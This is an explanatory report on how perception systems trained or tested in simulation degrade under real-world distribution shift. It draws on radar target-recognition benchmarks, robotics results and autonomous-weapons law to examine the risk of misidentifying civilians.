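# From simulation to the real world: machine perception, distribution shift and the risk of civilian harm

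## Simulation, machine perception and distribution shift

A perception system is a set of sensors and software that uses measurements, such as camera images or radar returns, to identify and locate objects. Driverless cars use them to find pedestrians, and some weapons use them to find tanks. Engineers train and test many of these systems partly in simulation, because simulated crashes hurt nobody and a computer can run thousands of them at once. Sometimes they also compare a system's performance with people's, either in a simulator or in a controlled trial with good light and familiar objects, and the system sometimes does better.

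A good test score does not by itself show how the same system will perform in smoke, snow or glare, or against an opponent who wants it to fail. Applying the score to other conditions requires either a new test or an argument that the two sets of conditions are alike in the ways that matter. When the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) released its 2021 report *Known Unknowns*, it warned that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in real use exactly as they did in development or testing, especially in war. Whether test results hold in real use is a practical question, because Ukrainian officials and specialists attribute the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to a Russian drone whose software picked its own final target, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Outlook India (2026).

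### From light to a decision

Take a car driving at dusk in light snow. Twenty-five metres ahead, a woman steps off the kerb.

First, the camera's lens focuses light onto a sensor chip, which outputs a grid of numbers, a few for each point in the picture. If a snowflake on the lens covers the woman's legs, the chip can't record them, and no later step can recover them from that frame. Preprocessing software then brightens the dark picture, corrects the lens distortion and shrinks the image to the size the next program takes. If the car also has radar, the software usually lines up radar returns with points in the picture at this stage.

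The next step, detection, searches for regions that contain an object. A neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting millions of numbers on example data) draws a box around the woman, and perhaps another around a litter bin. Classification then gives each box a label and a score, such as "pedestrian, 0.83". Many networks do both in one pass, but the distinction matters because the two steps can fail separately. The network may draw no box around the woman, or draw the box correctly and label it "bin".

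A single frame doesn't show motion, so tracking software compares boxes across frames, works out which belong to the same object, and estimates its speed and heading. Tracking can fill in a few frames where snow spoiled the detection, but it can also confuse the woman with someone walking behind her. The perception system then outputs a short list: pedestrian, 25 metres ahead, moving left at walking pace. Planning software uses the list to brake, or in a simpler car a buzzer warns the driver.

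Each stage works only on the output of the stage before it, and the final list contains no record of the snowflake. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote UNIDIR's 2021 report, told Popular Science that an error in collecting data, interpreting it or informing a human could have "cascading effects". He gave the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers who act on that rating might not know it was wrong or have time to check it.

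A weapon's performance also depends on steps before and after perception. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an autonomous weapon needs a sound target profile, which is the stored description of what counts as a target, such as a shape, a heat signature or a speed. The sensor must pick up the information that the profile calls for, the software and fuse must respond to it reliably, and the munition must hit the selected object. Even with a flawless camera, the weapon can select a school bus if the profile also fits one.

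### Three uses of simulation

Simulation enters this story in different roles, and people often run them together when they report that a system "worked in simulation".

The survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, gives a clean way to describe what a simulator is. The real world has rules for how things change after an action (its dynamics), and it has a relation between the state of things and what a sensor delivers (the observation model). A simulator replaces both with approximations. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one, in what is sensed and in how things move. The performance gap is the difference in how well the same system does in each. If $J(\pi)$ is the average score that a system $\pi$ earns, then

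$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|.$$

The size of the gap between a simulator and the real world doesn't determine the size of the gap in a system's performance. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a crude simulator can still produce a system that works in the real world if the system is robust to the differences. Conversely, a system can score highly in simulation by exploiting an error in the simulator, and then even a small error is enough to make the score worthless.

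Simulation can produce training data. A rendering program that draws a street can automatically label every point in the picture because it placed every object itself. It can also produce scenes that are rarely captured in real images, such as a child running into the road in a snowstorm. Armed forces have the same interest in simulation, since real images of rare targets are hard to collect. UNIDIR's *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2023) cites work from the US Army's research laboratory on synthetic images for detecting people. If the trained network then outscores people on new images from the same rendering program, the score establishes only that the network has learned that program's pictures well.

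Engineers also use simulation to test a finished system, wherever its training data came from, by running it through scenarios. The main attraction is that they can replay the same junction a hundred times and change only the density of the fog, which is impossible on a real road. A pass means that the system copes with the situations somebody thought to include, as the simulator renders them. A failure is probably more informative, because it identifies a specific situation that the engineers can check on a real track, though it may turn out to be a quirk of the simulator.

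Then there are contests, in which a machine and a person do the same task and someone compares the scores. Air combat and drone racing are the familiar examples. A contest measures a difference:

$$A_{\text{sim}} = J_{\text{sim}}(\text{machine}) - J_{\text{sim}}(\text{human}).$$

A buyer or a commander wants to know $A_{\text{real}}$, the same difference in the real world, and both terms on the right-hand side change with the move out of simulation. Snow degrades human eyesight too. A pilot in a simulator feels no acceleration and can't die, and might fly worse than in an aircraft, or more recklessly. So even knowing the machine's performance gap exactly wouldn't settle whether its advantage over people survives. That also requires the human's gap, which contests staged in only one setting don't measure.

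The result of any contest also has to be interpreted in light of the input the machine received. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a simulator can supply the full state of the world without noise. A program that receives the opponent's exact position from the simulator skips the whole process of turning a camera image into a labelled object. Its win may provide a good deal of evidence about its tactics or control, but none about its perception.

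### What changes between training and use

Write $x$ for an input, such as an image, and $y$ for the label that the input deserves. The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ describes how often each pairing turns up. Classical learning theory assumes that this distribution is the same in training and afterwards, an assumption that, as *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) puts it, rarely holds in practice. Distribution shift is the name for its failure:

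$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x,y).$$

The same definition covers a system that engineers tested on one body of data and then used on another.

To see how the two sides can differ, split the joint distribution into factors. There are two ways to do it, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that models students' learning, sets out in one line:

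$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y).$$

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. A pedestrian in heavy snow is still a pedestrian, but few pictures from a dry summer street look like her. Popular Science gives the military example of a camera trained in the desert glare of White Sands Missile Range that misreads a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. The correct label for each picture is unchanged in both cases, but a network can still make mistakes because training gives it only an approximation to the correct labelling, fitted to the training pictures.

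Label shift is a change in how common each class is, $P(y)$, while each class keeps its usual appearance. It occurs when a network trained on city-centre footage, with people in nearly every frame, is used on a motorway, where there are almost none. It also occurs when a tank detector is tuned on a test range where half the vehicles are tanks and then used on a road full of refugees.

In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes while $P(x)$ does not, so the inputs look the same as before but the correct answer is different. Software trained in California to treat a right turn on red after stopping as legal will be wrong about the same scene in New York City. From the air, a school can look the same before and after soldiers set up a firing position inside, but its status under the law of war changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) connects concept shift with classes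 that depend on a frame of reference, and gives the example of local news, which depends on where the newspaper is based. "Friend" and "enemy" also depend on a frame of reference, so when both armies drive the same model of tank, a picture of the tank alone isn't enough to tell which one it is.

Covariate shift and label shift are easy to confuse because both change the mix of pictures a system receives. Under covariate shift, the probability that a given picture shows a person stays the same. Under label shift, people and signposts look the same as before, but how often each appears changes, so the best guess for an unclear picture can change too. A blurred upright shape that was probably a person downtown is probably a signpost on the motorway.

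In practice, the shifts usually occur together. When a drone unit moves from a summer front to a winter one, its images show snow and fewer civilian cars on the roads, and some of the vehicles may have been captured and now be in use by the other side.

A single input is called out-of-distribution when it is unlike those the system was trained on. An extreme case is an object from a class that training never included. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list of labels will mislabel such an object if the right label isn't on the list.

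### Counting errors

A system that searches for targets can raise a false alarm, which is a report of a target that is not there, or miss a target that is. Recall is the share of real targets that the system reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. The base rate is the share of real targets among everything the system examines.

Whether misses or false alarms are more dangerous depends on what the system is meant to detect. A car that detects pedestrians does the most harm when it misses one. For a weapon that detects tanks, false alarms are worse, because the supposed tank may be a van with a family inside.

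Precision depends heavily on the base rate, and this is where label shift does its work. Call the base rate $b$, the recall $r$, and the share of non-targets that set off a false alarm $f$. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

In this invented example, a detector scans 10,000 vehicles in each place. It correctly identifies 90% of military vehicles and mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for military ones.

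| | Test range | Public road |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correctly reported | 4,500 | 90 |
| Missed | 500 | 10 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 95% | 15% |

The detector distinguishes between vehicles as well on the road as on the range, with the same recall and the same false-alarm rate per civilian vehicle. Yet 19 in 20 of its reports are correct on the range, compared with fewer than one in six on the road. Overall accuracy, the share of all vehicles that the detector sorts correctly, rises from 92.5% to about 95%, because nearly all vehicles on the road are civilian and the detector correctly leaves most of them unreported. A single accuracy figure for a detector of rare things therefore leaves out the most important number, which is the share of its reports that are correct.

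### Autonomous weapons and the rule of distinction

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that matches its target profile. The ICRC explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that this person does not know specifically who or what the weapon will strike, or precisely where or when. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons. No treaty yet defines the term, and the states that met in Geneva in November 2026 agreed only on a two-year process to develop an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

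The definition excludes two kinds of software that news reports often group with autonomous weapons. Decision-support software suggests targets to a person, who then decides whether to attack. An error in its output can still kill, but only if somebody approves the attack. Terminal guidance steers the last seconds of flight after a person has chosen the target. The ICRC calls this "locking on" to a pre-defined target and does not consider it enough to make a weapon autonomous. Outlook India describes Ukrainian interceptor drones that work this way. The operator picks an incoming drone and gives the order, and the software completes the interception. Such a weapon needs good tracking to stay on one object. An autonomous weapon must also detect and classify objects correctly, because no person looks at the object before the strike.

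All of these weapons must meet the standard set by the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. Each side in a conflict must always distinguish combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects such as homes and schools. It may aim its attacks only at combatants and military objectives.

The rule of distinction comes first in the ICRC's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*. Its categories are legal, while a perception system outputs labels such as "truck", "person" and "building". A warship is a military objective by its nature, so its label and its legal category nearly coincide. A truck or an apartment block becomes a military objective only through its purpose or use, and a soldier who surrenders is protected from that moment. The ICRC argues that such judgements depend on context and values and are hard to reduce entirely to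 a formula. If that's right, a user could break the rule even with a system that labels every truck correctly in any weather.

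## How simulated images differ from real ones, and training that narrows the gap

Suppose an engineer wants to train the car from the opening example on pictures of a woman stepping off a kerb in the snow. Instead of waiting for this to happen, the engineer builds the street in a simulator. A rendering program computes what a camera would record from a description of the scene's shapes, materials and lights. The picture can contain only what the description contains, and any shortcut in the computation affects the pixels.

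Aljalbout and colleagues put a size on this mismatch by dividing the reality gap mainly into a perception gap and a dynamics gap. The perception gap is

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{real}}\big[\,D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big].$$

Take a state of the world $s$ that really occurs, such as the woman at that spot in that snow. A real camera could deliver a range of slightly different images of it, some more likely than others, and $O_{\text{real}}$ describes that range. $O_{\text{sim}}$ describes the range that the simulator would deliver. $D$ is any measure of how far apart the two lie, and the formula averages it over all the states that occur in reality. The dynamics gap has the same form, but compares what happens next instead of what the camera records:

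$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \text{real}}\big[\,D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big].$$

Here $a$ is an action, such as braking, and $T$ describes the states that can follow it.

Neither formula refers to a particular network, so two systems trained in the same simulator can have very different performance gaps. Because the perception gap is an average, a simulator that draws clear noon streets almost perfectly and snow badly has a small gap in a city where it rarely snows. A system trained in that simulator may still miss a pedestrian when it does snow.

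*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that a single experiment can also mix real and simulated parts. If an engineer runs a car's real driving software on a simulated street, the images differ from real ones, but the software is the same as in the real car.

### From the scene to the pixel

Simulated and real images differ first in what the scene contains. Real streets are full of cables, bins, wet leaves and people half hidden behind parked vans. Simulators tend to use clean layouts and simplified shapes because these are faster to compute, and their pedestrians usually follow preset movement patterns. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review of detectors trained on synthetic images, lists background complexity, partly hidden objects and unfamiliar distractors among the factors that determine whether such a detector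 works on real images.

Real surfaces reflect light differently. Wet asphalt mirrors headlamps, while a dark coat absorbs most of the light that reaches it. A simulator that gives every surface one of a few generic materials loses these differences, along with the fine texture that distinguishes cloth from painted metal. Ray tracing, which follows individual paths of light as they bounce, recovers much of this realism but is slow. Marangola, Bronars and colleagues, a robotics team at MIT, compared it with a cruder, faster way of drawing images and chose the faster method because ray tracing took up most of their training time.

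In bad weather, the air between a person and the camera scatters light. Fog reduces contrast more with distance, while falling snow hides small patches of the scene that change from frame to frame. Simulating this properly means computing the scattering along each line of sight, which takes much more computation than adding a grey layer to a clear image. *RALAD* (2025) cites SynFog, a dataset of photorealistic synthetic images, as an example of the more careful approach, and warns that such methods require a lot of computation in complex scenes with a lot of movement.

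The simplest simulated camera is a pinhole with no lens. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators built for speed leave out lens flare, the coloured fringes that real lenses produce at edges, and other optical faults. Many simulators add random noise of the same strength everywhere, but noise in a real sensor depends on temperature, light and motion, and it often persists from one frame to the next. Tracking software can average out a speck that appears in only one frame, but it may treat one that stays in place as an object.

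Software compresses video sent over a link, which discards fine detail and, when bandwidth runs short, leaves blocks and smears around anything that moves. Simulated frames that go straight from the rendering program into the training set have none of these defects. Engineers can easily add them by running the frames through the same compression software, as long as they know what settings the link will use when reception is poor.

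Simulated images also differ from real ones in timing. Many real cameras read out the image row by row, so a fast car appears to lean, and anything that moves during the exposure blurs. A simple simulator renders each frame as if nothing were moving, so its images show neither effect. It also delivers every frame on time, whereas real systems lose some data and deliver some of it late. With a delay of a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour is 1.4 metres ahead of where its software places it.

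Aljalbout and colleagues say that depth images and point clouds (sets of measured points in space) have a smaller reality gap than colour images. This is plausible because a simulator needs only the shape of the street to produce them, not its colours. But lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives different readings for different materials and angles, and simulators reproduce this variation poorly. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025), a paper on simulated lidar for driving, reports that training detectors only on synthetic data had until then made them far worse on real data.

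Neither looking at the images nor using the standard automatic measures is a reliable way to judge how large the gap is. The automatic measures compare images using summary numbers from a neural network, and *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap* (2025) found that these numbers mostly reflect the images' content. They group a real driving dataset with its own synthetic copy, because both show the same streets, and separate it from other real datasets. The paper's method separates style from content, which lets it distinguish real images from synthetic ones.

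### Radar images and the SAMPLE benchmark

Radar is a harder case than the camera. Synthetic aperture radar sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into one picture, as if a much longer antenna had recorded them. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) explains that each pixel holds information about the energy and timing of the echoes, and that the pictures can be noisy, coarse and geometrically distorted, so only experienced analysts can tell similar ones apart.

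A flat metal plate returns a strong echo only if it faces the radar, and two plates that meet at a right angle form a corner that can look bright from some directions and disappear from others. Turning a vehicle slightly, swinging its turret or removing its fuel barrel changes the pattern of bright points. A bumper modelled a few centimetres too high makes hardly any difference in an ordinary photograph, but in a radar image it can create a bright corner that the real vehicle doesn't have.

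Most research on recognising vehicles in radar images uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a dataset that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA collected in the 1990s. Its standard test covers ten vehicle classes. Researchers train on 3,671 images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. Many programs now score close to the maximum, but *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) argues that high scores under MSTAR's ideal recording conditions don't show that the problem is solved. One reason is that the same vehicles stand in the same places in the training and test images, so a network can recognise a vehicle by the ground around it.

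The same laboratory released SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) in 2019 to study the step from simulated to measured images. It pairs about 1,300 measured images, again from ten classes, with simulated images of the same vehicle from the same angle. In 2021, Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues trained classifiers on the simulated half and tested them on the measured half. A plain network classified 63.8% of the measured images correctly. The best combination of training techniques raised this to 91.1%, and averaging several networks raised it to almost 95%.

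The gap is wider than that result suggests, and Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) explain why in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (ATR stands for automatic target recognition). The makers of SAMPLE based their computer models on the same vehicles that the radar measured, using notes and photographs from the day. They also shifted each measured image so that the vehicle was in exactly the same position as in the matching simulated image. Nobody can do this in real use, because finding the matching image requires knowing what the vehicle is. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) also notes that SAMPLE covers only headings from 10 to 80 degrees of the full circle.

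Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux made a rougher training set from ready-made 3D models they found on the internet. The models had errors, such as a truck that was 40 centimetres too long, a bulldozer blade that was raised when the real one lay on the ground, and a log on the back of one vehicle that had the reflective properties of metal. They trained networks on images simulated from these models, using Inkawhich's techniques, and tested them on MSTAR's measured images, averaging 50 training runs for each technique.

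| Training technique | Original SAMPLE | Rougher simulation | Rougher simulation, vehicles shifted at random in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 23.5% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial training | 76.8% | 27.2% | 54.5% |
| Label smoothing, noise and dropout | 91.1% | 20.3% | 31.4% |

Adversarial training alters each training image slightly in the direction that most confuses the network. The techniques in the last row keep the network from becoming too certain, add random noise to the images and switch off random parts of the network during training. Guessing among the ten classes would score about 10%. The combination that did best on SAMPLE did worse on the rougher data than using no technique at all, so choosing a method by its SAMPLE score would have reduced accuracy on that data. All the training runs converged normally, so the problem wasn't visible during training.

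The three researchers considered whether the simulator was to blame, but two of their results count against that explanation. They raised accuracy to 75% by using a different training method on the same simulated data, which would be hard if the data were useless. Accuracy also fell from almost 95% to 66% when they kept SAMPLE's simulated images the same and changed only the measured ones, undoing the artificial centring and adding variants of two vehicles.

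The choice of simulator does affect accuracy on real images, though. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, compared two simulators using the same 3D models, materials and training method. One detects particular shapes, such as plates and corners, and calculates each one's echo by formula. The other traces rays as they bounce. Networks trained on images from the first classified 80.6% of the measured MSTAR images correctly, compared with 86.4% for those trained on images from the second. Training on both raised this to 87.9%. Yet the researchers say that, without labels, it is hard to tell the simulated images from the measured ones by eye.

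The remaining errors were unevenly spread across the vehicles. The networks recognised the bulldozer 99% of the time, but mistook one Soviet tank, the T-72, for an older one, the T-62, in 20.4% of its images. An average accuracy of 87.9% can therefore hide a much higher error rate for one class. Most of the 2025 team work for the company that develops both simulators, so an outside replication would be useful. They do report similar results from a blind trial on other vehicles with another radar, in which the people who trained the networks never saw the test data.

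### Domain randomization

If engineers can't make a simulator match reality, they can vary the simulation so widely that reality falls within its range. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces this idea to Jakobi, who proposed in 1997 that robot designers should completely randomize the simulated features that have no basis in reality and slightly randomize those that do.

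Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied domain randomization to camera images. They trained a detector only on simulated scenes with random, deliberately unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, even with other objects in the way. A robot arm then used the detector to pick up objects from a cluttered table. As far as the researchers knew, this was the first time a deep network trained only on simulated colour images had been used to control a real robot.

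The method needs a simulator, a list of properties to vary and a range for each. It needs no real images, which is its main attraction. The assumption behind it is clearest in the notation of Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Segmented Randomization*, slightly simplified here. Split whatever an image contains into features $Z_k$ that simulation and reality share and features $Z_v$ that belong only to one of them, and let $Y$ be the label. Randomizing $Z_v$ amounts to averaging over it:

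$$P(Z_k, Y) = \int P(Z_k, Z_v, Y)\, dZ_v.$$

After this averaging, $Z_v$ no longer helps predict the label, so the network has to rely on $Z_k$. Someone has to decide which features belong in $Z_v$ and which in $Z_k$, and that decision can be wrong. For example, the red cross on an ambulance is part of the vehicle's texture, so if texture is randomized because it seems safe to do so, a network that learns to ignore paint also learns to ignore the cross.

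Randomization also can't cover an effect that the simulator lacks. Varying brightness, for example, doesn't produce the slant caused by a camera that records row by row. In radar, Kim and colleagues trace much of the gap to the background, which SAMPLE's simulation treats as one uniform rough surface. Real ground differs from that surface in average brightness and graininess. They report that earlier attempts to vary the simulation itself, for instance by changing how many times the rays bounce, improved accuracy only slightly at best and sometimes reduced it.

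The results are mixed. Heavy randomization, together with adversarial training, raised Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux's result from about 55% to 75%. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, trained a robot to pick up and place objects in simulated scenes that randomly combined 21 tabletop textures and 21 backgrounds. But on a real table, it succeeded in only 10.9% of attempts, compared with 71.9% for the same model trained only on a few dozen real demonstrations. Twenty-one textures is not a very wide range, so this is weak evidence against randomization in general. It is better evidence that varying a scene's appearance doesn't make up for having no real examples.

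### Adapting to unlabelled real images

Real images are often easier to get than labels for them. A car with a camera can record thousands of hours of street, but somebody has to be paid to draw boxes around the pedestrians. Domain adaptation uses labelled simulated images together with real ones that may have no labels. One version trains the network to label the simulated images correctly while also making its internal features look alike for both kinds:

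$$L = L_{\text{label}}(\text{simulated}) + \lambda\, D(\text{features}_{\text{sim}}, \text{features}_{\text{real}}).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second aim. Another version leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a second network to repaint the simulated images in the style of the real ones.

Both versions assume that the two sets of images differ in style but not much in content. Label shift breaks this assumption. If half the simulated vehicles are tanks and the real footage shows almost none, the features can match overall only if the network gives some real lorries the features of simulated tanks. The $D$ term then gets smaller while classification gets worse, and nobody can detect this without labels on the real images.

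Repainting has had some success in radar. Two teams reported accuracies of almost 95% with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. An earlier attempt with a different kind of network reached only 55%. Camus and a different set of co-authors showed in 2020 that this kind of repainting fails for vehicle classes missing from the repainting network's training data. That is a serious limit, because the main reason to simulate is to cover rare vehicles for which there are no real images.

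### Calibrating the simulator

Calibration spends the real measurements on the simulator instead of the network. Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, describe a typical case with a robot arm. They measured their real camera's focal length and its position relative to the arm, then gave the simulated camera the same values, adjusted for the way their software crops each picture. For the motors, they made the real joints swing back and forth with a changing rhythm and recorded the angles $q$ and speeds $\dot q$. They replayed the same commands in the simulator and let a search program adjust friction and motor settings, together called $\theta$, to make the two recordings agree:

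$$\min_{\theta}\; \overline{(q_{\text{sim}}-q_{\text{real}})^2} + \overline{(\dot q_{\text{sim}}-\dot q_{\text{real}})^2},$$

where the bars stand for averages over time and joints.

Calibration assumes that some setting of $\theta$ makes the simulator accurate. As Aljalbout and colleagues point out, it may not help if the simulator's basic physics is wrong, for instance if it treats a flexible part as rigid. Engineers can then train a network to predict the simulator's remaining errors, as the builders of some racing drones did. Other engineers rebuild an entire scene from photographs of the real place.

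Calibration fits a simulator to the particular hardware that was measured, and the fit gets worse as motors wear and lenses get scratched. A simulator can also fit its test too well. SAMPLE's simulated vehicles match the measured ones very closely, so a score on SAMPLE is little guide to performance on vehicles that nobody has measured.

### Training on simulated and real data together

Co-training is the bluntest remedy. The engineer mixes the two kinds of data and minimises

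$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{real}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the simulated part. Simulation provides variety, and the real data keep the network tied to what the camera delivers.

Shi and colleagues tested this on four tabletop tasks: picking up and placing an object, pushing a cube, opening a drawer, and closing it. They used OpenVLA and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each task had 20 to 50 real demonstrations, recorded by people steering the robot, and 1,000 simulated ones. When trained only on real demonstrations, OpenVLA succeeded in 9.1% of real-world attempts on average. Training on both real and simulated demonstrations raised this to 40.0%. The team then added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises in the simulator by trial and error and gets a reward for success, while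 continuing to train on the real demonstrations. This raised OpenVLA's success rate to 64.0%. The corresponding figures for π0.5 were 26.7%, 45.9% and 66.1%.

These are large gains from an imperfect simulator, though they rest on one trained model per condition and as few as ten attempts per drawer task in each of two sessions. The average also hides a case where the simple mixture did not help. On picking and placing, π0.5 scored 71.9% with real data alone and 68.8% with the mixture, a difference well within the noise. Simulated demonstrations seem to help most where a model trained only on real ones performs poorly.

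Driving research shows a similar pattern, with some disagreement. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) used the driving simulator CARLA to study event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. Detectors trained only on simulated data did poorly on real data but improved markedly once the training set included even a little real data. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2025) took more care to isolate the cause by simulating the same location that had been scanned with real sensors, so that differences in scenery couldn't be mistaken for flaws in the simulation. Networks that label each point in a scan maintained their performance when half of the training data was synthetic. However, *Synth It Like KITTI* reports that in earlier lidar work, networks trained first on synthetic data and then on real data did no better than networks trained on real data alone.

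Camus, Houssay and colleagues, the French radar team, question whether real images belong in the training set and suggest that real measurements are more useful for adjusting the simulator and checking the finished classifier. This makes sense when there are only a few real images, because an image used for training can't also serve as an independent check.

### Close in simulation, far apart in reality

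All of these remedies leave some of the gap, and how much remains depends on the system as well as the simulator. Marangola and colleagues compared two ways of training a robot arm guided by a camera on its wrist. In the usual method, a teacher program first learns the task using exact object positions from the simulator, and a student program that gets only camera images then learns to copy the teacher's movements. In the other, the camera-based program learns from rewards, without a teacher. Both methods used the same calibrated and randomized simulator, the same network design and the same amount of computing.

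| Task | Training | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | Direct | 82.3% | 66.7% |
| Inserting a peg | Teacher and student | 78.5% | 23.3% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | Direct | 99.3% | 76.7% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | Teacher and student | 93.6% | 30.0% |
| Lifting a cube | Direct | 99.7% | 100% |
| Lifting a cube | Teacher and student | 96.4% | 100% |

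On the peg task, the two methods differed by about 4 percentage points in simulation but by 43 in reality. In the real trials, one method succeeded in 20 of 30 attempts and the other in 7 of 30, a gap too wide for chance variation between attempts to explain. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because the team reports only the best of three training runs for each method.

The researchers' explanation is that direct training produces a program that copes better with change of any kind. They tested this inside the simulator by making objects heavier, moving the camera's view and pushing the arm. The student programs lost about 42% of their success rate, compared with 14% for the directly trained ones.

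The part of the network that processes the image made an even bigger difference. The team tried several vision networks on the peg task that other researchers had already trained on large collections of images. The best three scored 82.2%, 73.4% and 73.2% in simulation. On the real arm they scored 66.7%, 3.3% and 10.0%, or 20, 1 and 3 successes in 30 attempts. Anyone choosing by the simulated scores would have expected the second-best network to do about nine points worse than the best, but on the real arm it did 63 points worse.

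Both programs had learned to lift a cube reliably, but with four real objects that neither had been trained on, the directly trained program succeeded in 88.8% of attempts and the student in 50.0%.

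## How unfamiliar conditions turn into wrong labels

Training adjusts a network to lower its average error on the training images. The average counts each condition in proportion to how often it occurs, so a condition that supplies few of the images has little influence on the result, and one that supplies none has no influence at all. If $P(c)$ is the share of images that come from condition $c$, such as desert or snow, and $e_c$ is the network's error rate in that condition, its expected error is

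$$E = \sum_c P(c)\, e_c.$$

Take an invented detector that labels 98% of vehicles correctly in desert and 60% in snow. On a test set that is 5% snow, its accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 98\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 96.1\%.$$

An army then sends it to a place where 80% of the images show snow:

$$0.20 \times 98\% + 0.80 \times 60\% = 67.6\%.$$

The detector works as well in each condition as it did before, and only the weights have changed. (These numbers are made up, but Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that labels objects in drone footage, has reportedly done worse in snow too.)

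The weights also affect training. With 5% snow, raising the detector's accuracy in snow from 60% to 90% adds 1.5 points to the overall score. Raising its accuracy in desert from 98% to 99.6% adds slightly more, so training that optimizes only the average would favor the second change. If the training set has no snow, $e_{\text{snow}}$ drops out of the sum, and the network could get every snowy image wrong without lowering its score.

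Reporting accuracy separately for each condition would help, but it requires enough images of the rare ones. If a test set of 1,000 images contains 50 with snow, a measured accuracy of 60% on those 50 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 46% to 74%. The problem gets worse when engineers use such small groups to choose between versions of a network. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the rarest groups in all but one of the datasets had only two images each. Networks that did well on the images used to choose between them did much worse on the final test, probably because engineers who try enough versions will eventually find one that gets both rare images right by luck.

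### Shortcut learning

Low average error also doesn't reveal which features the network bases its labels on. If every training photograph of a tank was taken in autumn and every one of a truck in summer, the network can label every training photograph correctly from the colour of the leaves, without using the vehicle at all. Shortcut learning means relying on a cue like this, which coincides with the label in the training data but doesn't define it. Researchers call the link between such a cue and the label a spurious correlation.

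A well-known example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, but the problem has been measured better with wildlife cameras. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained almost 3,000 networks to recognise animals at three camera sites and tested them at a fourth. On up to 1,000 images from the fourth site, 16% of the total, the networks that had done best at the first three sites tended to do worst. These images included bobcats that were partly hidden or recorded in infrared. The remaining images looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight.

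A bobcat's correct label is the same at night as in daylight, so the networks probably relied on cues that came with daylight and a clear view. The networks that had learned these cues best would then have lost the most accuracy without them. The team inferred this from which images the networks got wrong. Proving it would require an experiment that changes only the lighting.

The sensor can also introduce a misleading cue. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers drew a line on every training photograph, whatever it showed, and then brightened the line in the test photographs, much as a camera fault might. The network's accuracy fell by at least 27%. A network can therefore come to depend on an artefact staying constant even when the artefact carries no information about the label.

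### The ground around the tank

Radar researchers have known about the problem for two decades. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured it with a modern network on the MSTAR radar images. The study blacked out the middle of every image, in both training and testing, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the vehicle correctly in 73.3% of images, compared with 99.1% for whole images and 10% for guessing.

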